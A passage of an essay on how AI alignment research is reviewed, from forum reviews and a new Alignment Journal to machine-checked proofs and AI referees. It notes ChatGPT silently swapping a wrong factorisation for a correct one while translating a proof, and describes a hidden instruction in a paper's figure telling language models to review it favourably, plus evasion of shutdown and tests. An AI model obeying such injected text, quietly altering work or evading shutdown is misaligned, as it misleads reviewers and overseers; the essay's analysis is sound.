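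Wentworth also replied that the forum was right to tolerate half-finished ideas, but he wanted authors to be able to ask for harsher treatment once they were confident. Readers would then try to demolish the post, and if they failed, others could reasonably trust it more. He offered several of his own posts for this and said that "true but not useful" would be a fair objection to them. Two years later, Jenner and colleagues critiqued his theory of natural abstractions in roughly this way.

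### A review that misread its author

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret did some reviews to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They hoped to develop guidelines that the forum could later adopt. For the first two reviews, they asked authors what they wanted reviewed.

The reviewers chose a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with 2020 AI methods and a trillion times more computing power. They wrote that the post was relevant mainly if someone could soon get that much computing power. Kokotajlo replied in a comment on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* that he neither assumed nor believed that anyone could.

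A calculation shows why he did not need to. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for advanced AI, and spread this chance evenly over the twelve tenfold increases that make up a trillion. The chance that a million times more would be enough is then 25%. If the post persuades you to raise the 50% to 80%, the 25% rises to 40%. You would then have reason to expect advanced AI sooner, even if nobody gets a trillion times more.

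An organiser of LessWrong's annual review of old posts later agreed that the reviewers had misdescribed the argument. The three reviewers were careful volunteers and Kokotajlo welcomed their attention, but they still made a mistake about relevance, which outsiders find hardest to judge. Because the review was public, Kokotajlo could publish a correction that every reader would see, which authors usually can't do when a journal rejects their paper in private.

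### Whether reviewers would catch anything

Around the end of 2022, a LessWrong post, *Review AI Alignment posts*, invited researchers to try reviewing alignment work again. LessWrong users were voting on the best posts of 2021, and had nominated 88 about alignment. The organiser hoped that reviews of these posts would show what a permanent review system should look like.

Rohin Shah, who had written a newsletter summarising alignment research, doubted that it would work. He wanted reviewers to check the details, but expected them to repeat old arguments about whether a line of work was worth doing. Readers can weigh a paper's evidence much better after someone has pointed out where it is stronger or weaker than it looks. But he thought reviewers would need better judgment than the authors to find those places, and he did not expect them to have it.

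One reply was that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the author. Suppose an author and a reviewer would each overlook 30% of the errors in a draft. Only 9% of the errors get past both of them if their blind spots are unrelated, compared with 30% if their blind spots are the same. Even a reviewer who overlooks half of all errors would cut the total to 15%, provided that the blind spots are unrelated. Shah accepted the point but still predicted that reviewers on the forum would not catch much. The calculation is a reason to recruit some reviewers from outside the field, who are less likely to share the authors' habits.

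Shah already reviewed papers privately for their authors. He estimated that a public review, which the forum did not pay for, would take about ten times as much work because he would have to explain himself to strangers and would hold himself to a higher standard.

Seb Farquhar suggested a journal for alignment research. He thought alignment researchers avoided existing venues because four months counted as a fast decision, referees put in little effort and complained about distractions, and many authors had never learned to write a machine learning paper. Some people had told him there was no problem, because researchers already sent drafts to their peers. He replied that researchers will probably seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is unpleasant to receive. He wanted first reviews within two weeks, and ideally a prediction market on each paper's eventual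 impact, with more weight for reviewers who forecast well. Another commenter preferred to pay for reviews on the existing forum, because a new journal would divide readers' attention.

### The ILIAD proceedings

The first serious attempt at a journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD in Berkeley in 2024. *Announcing ILIAD Theoretical AI Alignment Conference* lists Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy among the speakers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) describe how they turned the conference's workshop papers into a reviewed collection.

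The editors published nine papers and were pleased with the quality, but the process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two months at most. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so reviewers often lacked the relevant expertise. If a third of the authors could competently judge a given paper, for example, two random reviewers would both be unqualified 44% of the time. The editors also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard.

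Unlike most journals' editors, the editors here judge a paper by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than anything already written. They don't require it to be novel enough to "deserve" publication. When somebody asked whether they would consider a survey of the many definitions of "agent", they said they would love one. By this test, they could also accept a reconstruction like the one by Jenner and colleagues, which a referee looking for new theorems might reject.

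The editors preferred to leave topics such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to venues that already reviewed them well. For neglected topics, they would accept an imperfect review rather than none, and let the reviewers tell readers how unsure they were.

### Abstracts by reviewers

For the second issue, which followed the 2025 conference, the editors asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public abstract. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 for the abstract, and expected to spend about $850 per paper. Very few authors and reviewers quarreled over the abstract's wording, though the editors had worried that they would.

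One of these abstracts concerns the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson wanted a version of it for neural networks, which requires random networks that behave like random functions. They prove that very wide networks do so when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. ReLU averages about 0.4, so two unrelated inputs come out of a single ReLU layer with a correlation of about 0.32, and further layers increase it. Subtracting the average from ReLU prevents this.

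The authors' abstract presents the theorem as an exact condition. In a separate abstract, the reviewer calls the theorem a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful, and writes that the conjecture, if true, would give researchers a concrete standard for a full explanation of a network. In two paragraphs, the reviewer answers the questions about novelty and difficulty and comments on significance. In 2016, Open Philanthropy needed nine reviews and a long summary to get similar answers.

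Daniel Herrmann signed the abstract for a 2025 paper by Demski. The paper proposes a definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had lacked. It also proves that, in certain fair problems, an agent following updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Herrmann thought the definition might help the field compare decision theories. But he warned that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

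Neither abstract says whether the reviewer checked the proofs. In their instructions, the editors asked for strengths, weaknesses, caveats and related work, but not for this. A reviewer could add a sentence such as "I checked Theorem 1 line by line and only skimmed Theorem 2" with very little effort. A funder would then know whether the reviewer had checked the proofs, which Open Philanthropy never disclosed about the favourable review of logical induction.

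### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research and one of the ILIAD editors, is now setting up the Alignment Journal with Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), they and their colleagues argued that existing venues were not enough. In their view, traditional journals are slow, and their editors and reviewers seldom know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rush their reviewers. Workshops filter submissions poorly, and online forums give careful expert attention only to the most popular posts.

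The founders' main remedy is to pay reviewers. They proposed to start with $100 per review plus $20 per page, double that sum for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who also writes the public abstract would earn another $300. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review that arrives a week early, or $1,500 for an excellent review that arrives two weeks early and the abstract. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper, and point out that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce.

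This is a sensible use of money, but the page count leaves out appendices, where theorists often put their proofs, as in *Logical Induction*. A referee who spent a week on such an appendix would earn no more than one who skipped it, unless an editor noticed and doubled the fee. The founders say they may count an "effective page length" in unusual cases, but long appendices will not be unusual in a theory journal.

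Payment also excludes some good reviewers, because staff of the UK AI Security Institute, staff of American national laboratories and foreign students on some visas generally cannot accept it. The founders will offer to donate the money to a charity the reviewer chooses, which they admit is a weaker incentive. They also worry that payment will make people less willing to review out of goodwill, start disputes about what counts as an excellent review, or look to academics like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

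Before a paper goes to reviewers, the journal's software will use a language model to look for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If this proves reliable, the software may later send flawed papers straight back to their authors with an explanation. Reviewers may use AI systems as they like, and the journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for about $30. Reviewers will see that report only after submitting their own first report, so that it does not anchor them.

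The editors want papers whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Such work includes theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They particularly invite counterexamples, refutations of published results, and explanations of why an attempted formalisation failed. Harwood and Gillen's refutation of the proof about natural latents would fit, although most journals would hesitate to publish a refutation of a forum post.

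The founders originally said submissions would open in April at the earliest. By autumn they were inviting papers from selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission. So far, outsiders can judge only the design.

### Reviewers who know the authors

Perhaps five people work full-time on natural abstractions. If two of them write a paper, the other three probably know them well. Most papers first appear as preprints, and the journal requires this, so its reviewers will know whose work they are reading even if it hides the authors' names.

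The founders' main answer is to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Standard search tools match researchers who work on similar topics largely by who cites whom. If two communities study the same problem in different words and never cite each other, these tools will not connect them. A language model might find the connection, and editors can ignore its bad suggestions. The editors will also usually invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggest.

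They also plan to list every paper under review and let anyone volunteer to review it. Volunteers will be interested in the paper, which is hard to ensure by paying reviewers, but many will probably be the authors' admirers or opponents. Riedel and colleagues think this bias is no worse than the bias from letting authors suggest reviewers, and editors can turn volunteers down.

The journal will normally name the reviewers of papers it accepts, so readers can look up their ties to the authors. Reviewers of rejected papers will stay anonymous. A reviewer who recommends a friend's weak paper therefore risks some embarrassment, but one who unfairly blocks a rival's good paper does not. The founders acknowledge this danger and will let rejected authors publish the review discussion, so other specialists could see whether the objections made sense.

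The fees may tilt reviewers slightly toward acceptance, because only accepted papers get a public abstract and the reviewer who writes it earns an extra $300. If three reviewers are equally likely to write it, acceptance is worth about $100 to each. This is small compared with a reputation, but the editors could remove the incentive by paying the same amount for a short public explanation of each rejection, if the authors agree. These explanations would also help outsiders, who otherwise learn nothing from a failed submission.

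The editors belong to the small field whose papers they judge. Kosoy, a senior editor, is also the leading expert on infra-Bayesianism, so for papers on that subject the journal will have to choose between its best-qualified editor and its most independent ones. Christiano, the technical adviser who took the most favourable view of MIRI's work in 2016, sits on the advisory board. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but one of them may act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against editors. Because the field is so small, the policy on conflicts of interest matters more than the payment formula, but in April the founders still listed that policy as an open question.

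### Accepting papers without agreeing about relevance

The editors will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. To count as valuable, a paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. This requirement is stricter than the ILIAD test, but it still doesn't cover whether the work will make AI safer.

Suppose alignment theory consists of three schools, each convinced that the other two are wasting their time. A sound paper from any school could pass peer review, because that school would want to read it. Shah had said that everyone already knows the schools disagree about which work makes progress, and that most of their technical claims are not in dispute. A journal that checks the technical claims without judging which work makes progress is doing what referees do best, but it could publish a school's papers for years while outsiders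 correctly think that none of them will ever help. A funder should therefore treat acceptance as a judgment about the first four questions at most.

The reviewers' abstracts can make the fifth question easier to discuss. The ILIAD editors told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses and leave out overall verdicts. Rif Saurous did this for a paper by Aryeh Brill that models how a network of limited size divides its capacity between skills for single tasks and skills that help with all tasks. In the model, general skills appear suddenly once the network passes a certain size, which would matter to anyone worried about sudden jumps in what AI systems can do. Saurous wrote that the paper does not explain why the jump is sudden, leaves out training altogether, and gives little reason to prefer one set of parameter values over another. Safety researchers of any school can use these points to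 decide what to find out before relying on the result.

The founders also plan to keep the bar for acceptance modest and mark the best papers with awards such as "Paper of the Year". They concede that editors would then hand out most of the prestige through a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal. Conference committees agree least about which papers are outstanding, and editors who must compare a theorem about decision theory with one about neural networks are unlikely to do better.

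### Whether academics will take it seriously

The senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is an adviser. Most of these people earned their reputations outside agent foundations, which should reassure an academic who has never heard of MIRI. The funding is less independent, since it comes mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research, Riedel's employer. When a commenter asked about money from AI companies, the founders replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit.

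One reader complained that the founders had written their announcement for LessWrong, and that phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" would put off other academics. The founders replied that this was how they talked, but promised to write more conventionally. The complaint was fair, because a journal meant to bring in outsiders has to avoid insider language.

Another commenter thought most of the important questions about alignment were philosophical, and asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy. Riedel thought it risky for a new technical journal to seem soft, but added that there was "no point" in starting one that excluded the work that mattered. He asked for a list of papers that could serve as models. The journal's scope now includes moral philosophy and decision theory, so its referees could consider a paper like *Functional Decision Theory*, though they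 might raise the same objections as Schwarz.

Authors cannot publish the same paper in another journal or conference, so anyone who needs an academic job will hesitate to give a new journal their best work when an established one might take it. The journal will consider extended versions of conference papers, but its guidelines list proofs omitted from the conference version as an example of an insufficient addition. This is a strange rule for a theory journal. The proofs missing from the short version of *Logical Induction*, for example, were what most needed a careful referee. Reviewers have the final say on what is enough, so the editors could fix this by telling them to count unreviewed proofs.

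Academics will mostly judge the journal by its record. The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load, and author satisfaction, but none of these measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. One way to check would be to send papers to two separate sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did. A second set would cost roughly $75,000 for 25 papers, about as many submissions as the ILIAD proceedings handled. The result would be rough, because if the two sets disagreed about 23% of papers in the long run, a sample of 25 could easily show anything from 8% to 40%.

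Paying people to find errors in published papers would be cheaper. The editors could reward whoever found the first serious mistake in a proof and publish the correction beside the reviewers' abstract. At first, a low number of reward claims would be weak evidence that the papers were correct, since perhaps nobody would have looked for mistakes. But each confirmed mistake would show readers what the reviewers had missed, and anyone able to follow the proof could verify the mistake.

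## Machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers

A human referee has to read a proof before vouching for it, but a computer can check the proof instead if it is written for a proof assistant such as Lean. During 2026, AI systems became able to write such proofs for long and difficult theorems, and conferences tried out AI systems as referees. Both developments could help outsiders judge alignment theory, though on different questions.

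### How a reader can accept a proof without trusting its author

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and accepts only those that follow a fixed set of rules. For example, it accepts "B" after "A" and "if A, then B". Anyone can run the kernel on their own computer, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, a crank or a language model.

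One of the gaps that Reviewer A found in Lemma 7 of *Asymptotic Convergence* was the use of a random quantity in place of a fixed number. Lean, the proof-checking software, would have rejected that step because it treats the two as different types of object.

A person still has to check a few things, some of which are quick to check. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or assume an extra axiom, but Lean can list both. The kernel might have a bug, so careful readers use several independent checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's AI system, Claude, and its 17 million lines of Lean code were too many for anyone to read in a day. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,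 a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checkers had verified every step.

A person still has to read the definitions and the statement, because the kernel cannot check whether they mean what the author intended. On the Lean website's formalisation leaderboard, people likewise review each new problem before adding it, and software then verifies the solutions.

Mathematicians can usually state their theorems using definitions that many people have already tested. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) see little room for rigging the statement of a Lean proof about the Riemann zeta function, because it is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, a library that Lean users share. An alignment theorist would often have to write new definitions of "agent" and "shutdown", which far fewer people would have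 tested.

### A verified theorem about agents that cannot exist

An invented example is a theorem about a robot with an off switch. When somebody presses the switch, the robot can stop or continue. A reward function gives each action a number of points.

*Definition.* A robot is obedient if, for every reward function, the action it chooses when somebody presses the switch earns at least as many points as the other action.

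*Theorem.* Every obedient robot stops when somebody presses the switch.

*Proof.* Take the reward function that gives 1 point for stopping and 0 for continuing. An obedient robot chooses an action that earns at least as many points as the alternative, so it stops.

Lean would accept this proof, and a hurried reader might too. But the same argument with the points swapped proves that every obedient robot continues. No robot can do both, so no obedient robot can exist, and the theorem gives no assurance about any machine we could build.

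The mistake is the word "every" in "for every reward function". The author probably meant "for the reward function its designers gave it". With that correction, obedient robots exist, but the theorem now holds only if the designers gave stopping more points than continuing. Armstrong's early proposal failed to solve the problem of choosing points that make a robot accept shutdown without seeking it.

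A referee can guard against empty definitions by asking the author for a second formal proof that at least one agent meets the definition. The referee can also try to prove the opposite of the theorem from the same assumptions. Neither test would catch a definition that only useless agents meet, such as robots with no "continue" action. Turner made a similar criticism of his own theorem about power-seeking, that optimal policies exist but trained systems need not follow them.

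The words in a formal model can mislead in another way. In the theorem above, "stop" is only a label. A real robot might start a copy of itself on another computer and then stop, which would satisfy the corrected theorem even though the copy was still running. Lean can't detect this because the model doesn't include copies. A reader with no training in logic could notice it if the author explains the definitions in ordinary language.

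### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published what it considered significant enough. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

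According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals. Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that even these results' formal statements matched the original problems.

That left about 420 manuscripts for people to check. If each took a 40-hour week, one specialist would need more than eight years. The unformalised proofs may also be more likely to be flawed, because if OpenAI's software tried to formalise everything, the proofs it could not translate would include many of those with gaps.

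Errors turned up within a day. One manuscript had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and two others relied on the same construction, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more. Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit. A funder who had relied on either of the dependent papers would have been misled by a mistake in a paper they had not opened.

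Other manuscripts depend on each other too. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 73%.

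One of the clearest outside confirmations concerns the zeta function. The Riemann Hypothesis says that certain zeros of this function all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model generated a weaker claim, that none has a real part above 7/8. Someone outside the company repeated the Lean check. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis then confirmed the claim by another route, since 1/2 is less than 7/8. This shows that the claim is true, but it is no evidence that every line of the 199-page paper is right.

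Review of the unformalised manuscripts looks more like ordinary peer review, with less filtering beforehand. Specialists read whatever interests them. OpenAI has said it will add formal proofs as it obtains them, and has promised to fund workshops on the major results. It will post corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician found some papers so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

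Formal proofs also don't show whether a result is new. OpenAI had released ten other results in August, all with Lean proofs, and had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof assistant could not have detected the borrowed ideas, because it only checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms.

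### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

OpenAI's most famous proof shows a less obvious problem. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It published a written proof that they do not always have them, along with a formal proof in Lean. A reader would naturally assume that the Lean proof verified the written one.

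*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean proof can pass even when the written proof it was translated from is wrong. The researchers first gave ChatGPT a false proof of a simple true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed would have concluded that the written proof was correct.

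They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

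A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the machine-checked proof. Safety researchers would often also need to know which steps of the argument survive a small change, because engineers will rarely build exactly the system that the theorem describes. Researchers will look for this in the written explanation, which the computer has not checked and which may contain errors. An author could reduce this risk by formalising each lemma separately and linking it to the sentence it supports. A referee could then spot-check a few of the links.

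### Formal proofs in alignment theory

Alignment theorists have already used proof assistants. The early example is Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection theorems for HOL, and the best recent one is Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents. Harwood and Gillen searched the previous proof for a false step. They would not need to do that with Lorell's, but they would still have to check that its definitions of stochastic and deterministic latents match those in the conjecture. Experiments are more likely than Lean to show whether real AI systems have such latents.

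Until recently, formalising a long paper took so much expert labour that hardly any author would have done it for a referee. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. By September, Anthropic's AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said the same job took 30 hours. *Logical Induction* is short by comparison, though formalising it may require definitions that Mathlib lacks.

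Formalising old work can also reveal mistakes that referees missed. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom Math, a startup, found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. But when Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 textbooks, the result was full of errors. Independent experts were satisfied with the work by Anthropic and Axiom. A funder would be wise to pay independent experts for a similar check of the definitions.

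If prices keep falling, funders could reasonably ask for a Lean proof of any theorem that a large research programme depends on. This rule might push researchers towards claims that are easy to formalise, and Wentworth already complains that academics formalise too early. A funder could avoid this by applying the rule only to claims that researchers themselves call theorems.

### AI systems as referees

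Much of alignment theory contains no formal proof, so an AI reviewer has to read it more or less as a person would. The largest trial of AI reviewing so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. Each review cost less than a dollar and took less than a day.

The organisers then surveyed the participants and got 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine quality measures, including finding technical errors, where the gap was among the biggest. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something humans would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. Common complaints were that it nitpicked, sometimes misread the paper, and judged novelty and significance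 poorly.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a survey of what people thought of the reviews. They don't measure what share of the real errors the AI found or how many of its objections were wrong. Measuring that requires testing the AI on a mix of sound papers and papers with known errors.

False alarms matter because most submitted proofs may be roughly right. If 10 proofs in 100 are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, it will flag 8 faulty proofs and 18 sound ones. A funder who rejected every flagged paper would turn down 18 sound papers along with the 8 faulty ones. False alarms do less harm when an editor can look up the flagged line, as the Alignment Journal's editors plan to do, because they only take up some of the editor's time.

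Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which lemma worried them, and in under four minutes it pointed to the lines of code that needed five derivatives where the paper had four. They then traced the code themselves, so nobody had to trust ChatGPT's judgement.

Agreement with human experts is a weaker test. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, compared AI and human ratings of 33 to 45 papers. The strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlated with each other, though the sample leaves a wide margin of error. But the NeurIPS experiments showed that human reviewers often disagree, so an AI system could agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still miss most of what makes a paper good.

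AI systems can also help human reviewers write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, a language model read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was revised preferred the revised one 89% of the time. For a small field this may be the safer use, because a person remains responsible for the verdict.

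An author can try to manipulate an AI reviewer, which is much harder to do to a proof checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden instruction for any language model reading it to write a favourable review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper. Editors can search for hidden text, but they cannot as easily screen for a wrong argument that happens to persuade language models.

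### Safety research with a score

AI systems do best at safety research when they can test whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave AI systems ten failures to work on, all measurable with public benchmarks. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

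The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. They also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, devised methods that did worse than the best automated ones. Starting the AI researchers off with human ideas did not help.

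The comparison was somewhat unequal, since each person had one attempt at proposing a method and the result was compared with the best automated method. Still, an outsider can understand the finding without judging anyone's research taste. The held-back benchmark matters most because it makes it less likely that the AI researchers had merely learned to pass particular tests.

Open-ended research has no such score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues described two attempts to have AI systems do it. The researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. But judging the work required people who already knew the subject, as it did when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers.

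### Arguments that no experiment can settle yet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that conceptual alignment research, which relies mainly on argument, is harder to evaluate than empirical research. A typical question is whether a system that accepts shutdown while people can still overpower it will keep doing so once they can't. Researchers can run experiments on today's systems, but they still have to argue that the results will carry over to much more capable ones. If that argument is wrong, experiments may not reveal the error in time.

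*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what this would mean if AI systems did most of the research. It focuses on the danger that the research looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither the AI systems nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that their next system was safe when it was not. The paper sets aside the possibility that the AI systems sabotage the work. It also sets aside the possibility that they fail to find a solution, since people would at least know they had failed.

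Adding AI reviewers would help little if they and the author were all copies of one model, because they would probably miss the same errors. Models from different companies would be better, though they learn from much of the same text.

The best answer to Carlsmith is that the two kinds of research differ in degree. Benchmarks need interpretation too. A low score for deception could mean that a model is honest or that it recognises the test, and deciding which requires an argument about what the benchmark measures. Conceptual work often contains claims that people can check. Schwarz could test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about Joyce's theorem against the theorem's stated conditions, even though he and they could not settle whether to pay a blackmailer. An AI reviewer that reliably found mistakes in such claims would leave people with fewer and clearer disagreements to judge.

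This reply holds for many of the errors in earlier cases, including the false step in the natural latents proof and the overstated claim about Pac-Man. It is less convincing for forecasts. A reviewer can show that an argument about future AI systems depends on a doubtful premise, but neither a person nor a machine can yet check whether the premise is true.

Researchers could test AI reviewers on the checkable part by giving them conceptual papers in which specialists have already found mistakes. The specialists' reports would have to be unpublished, because the AI systems might have read published ones. The Alignment Journal should soon have suitable examples in its reports on rejected papers, if the authors and reviewers agree to share them.
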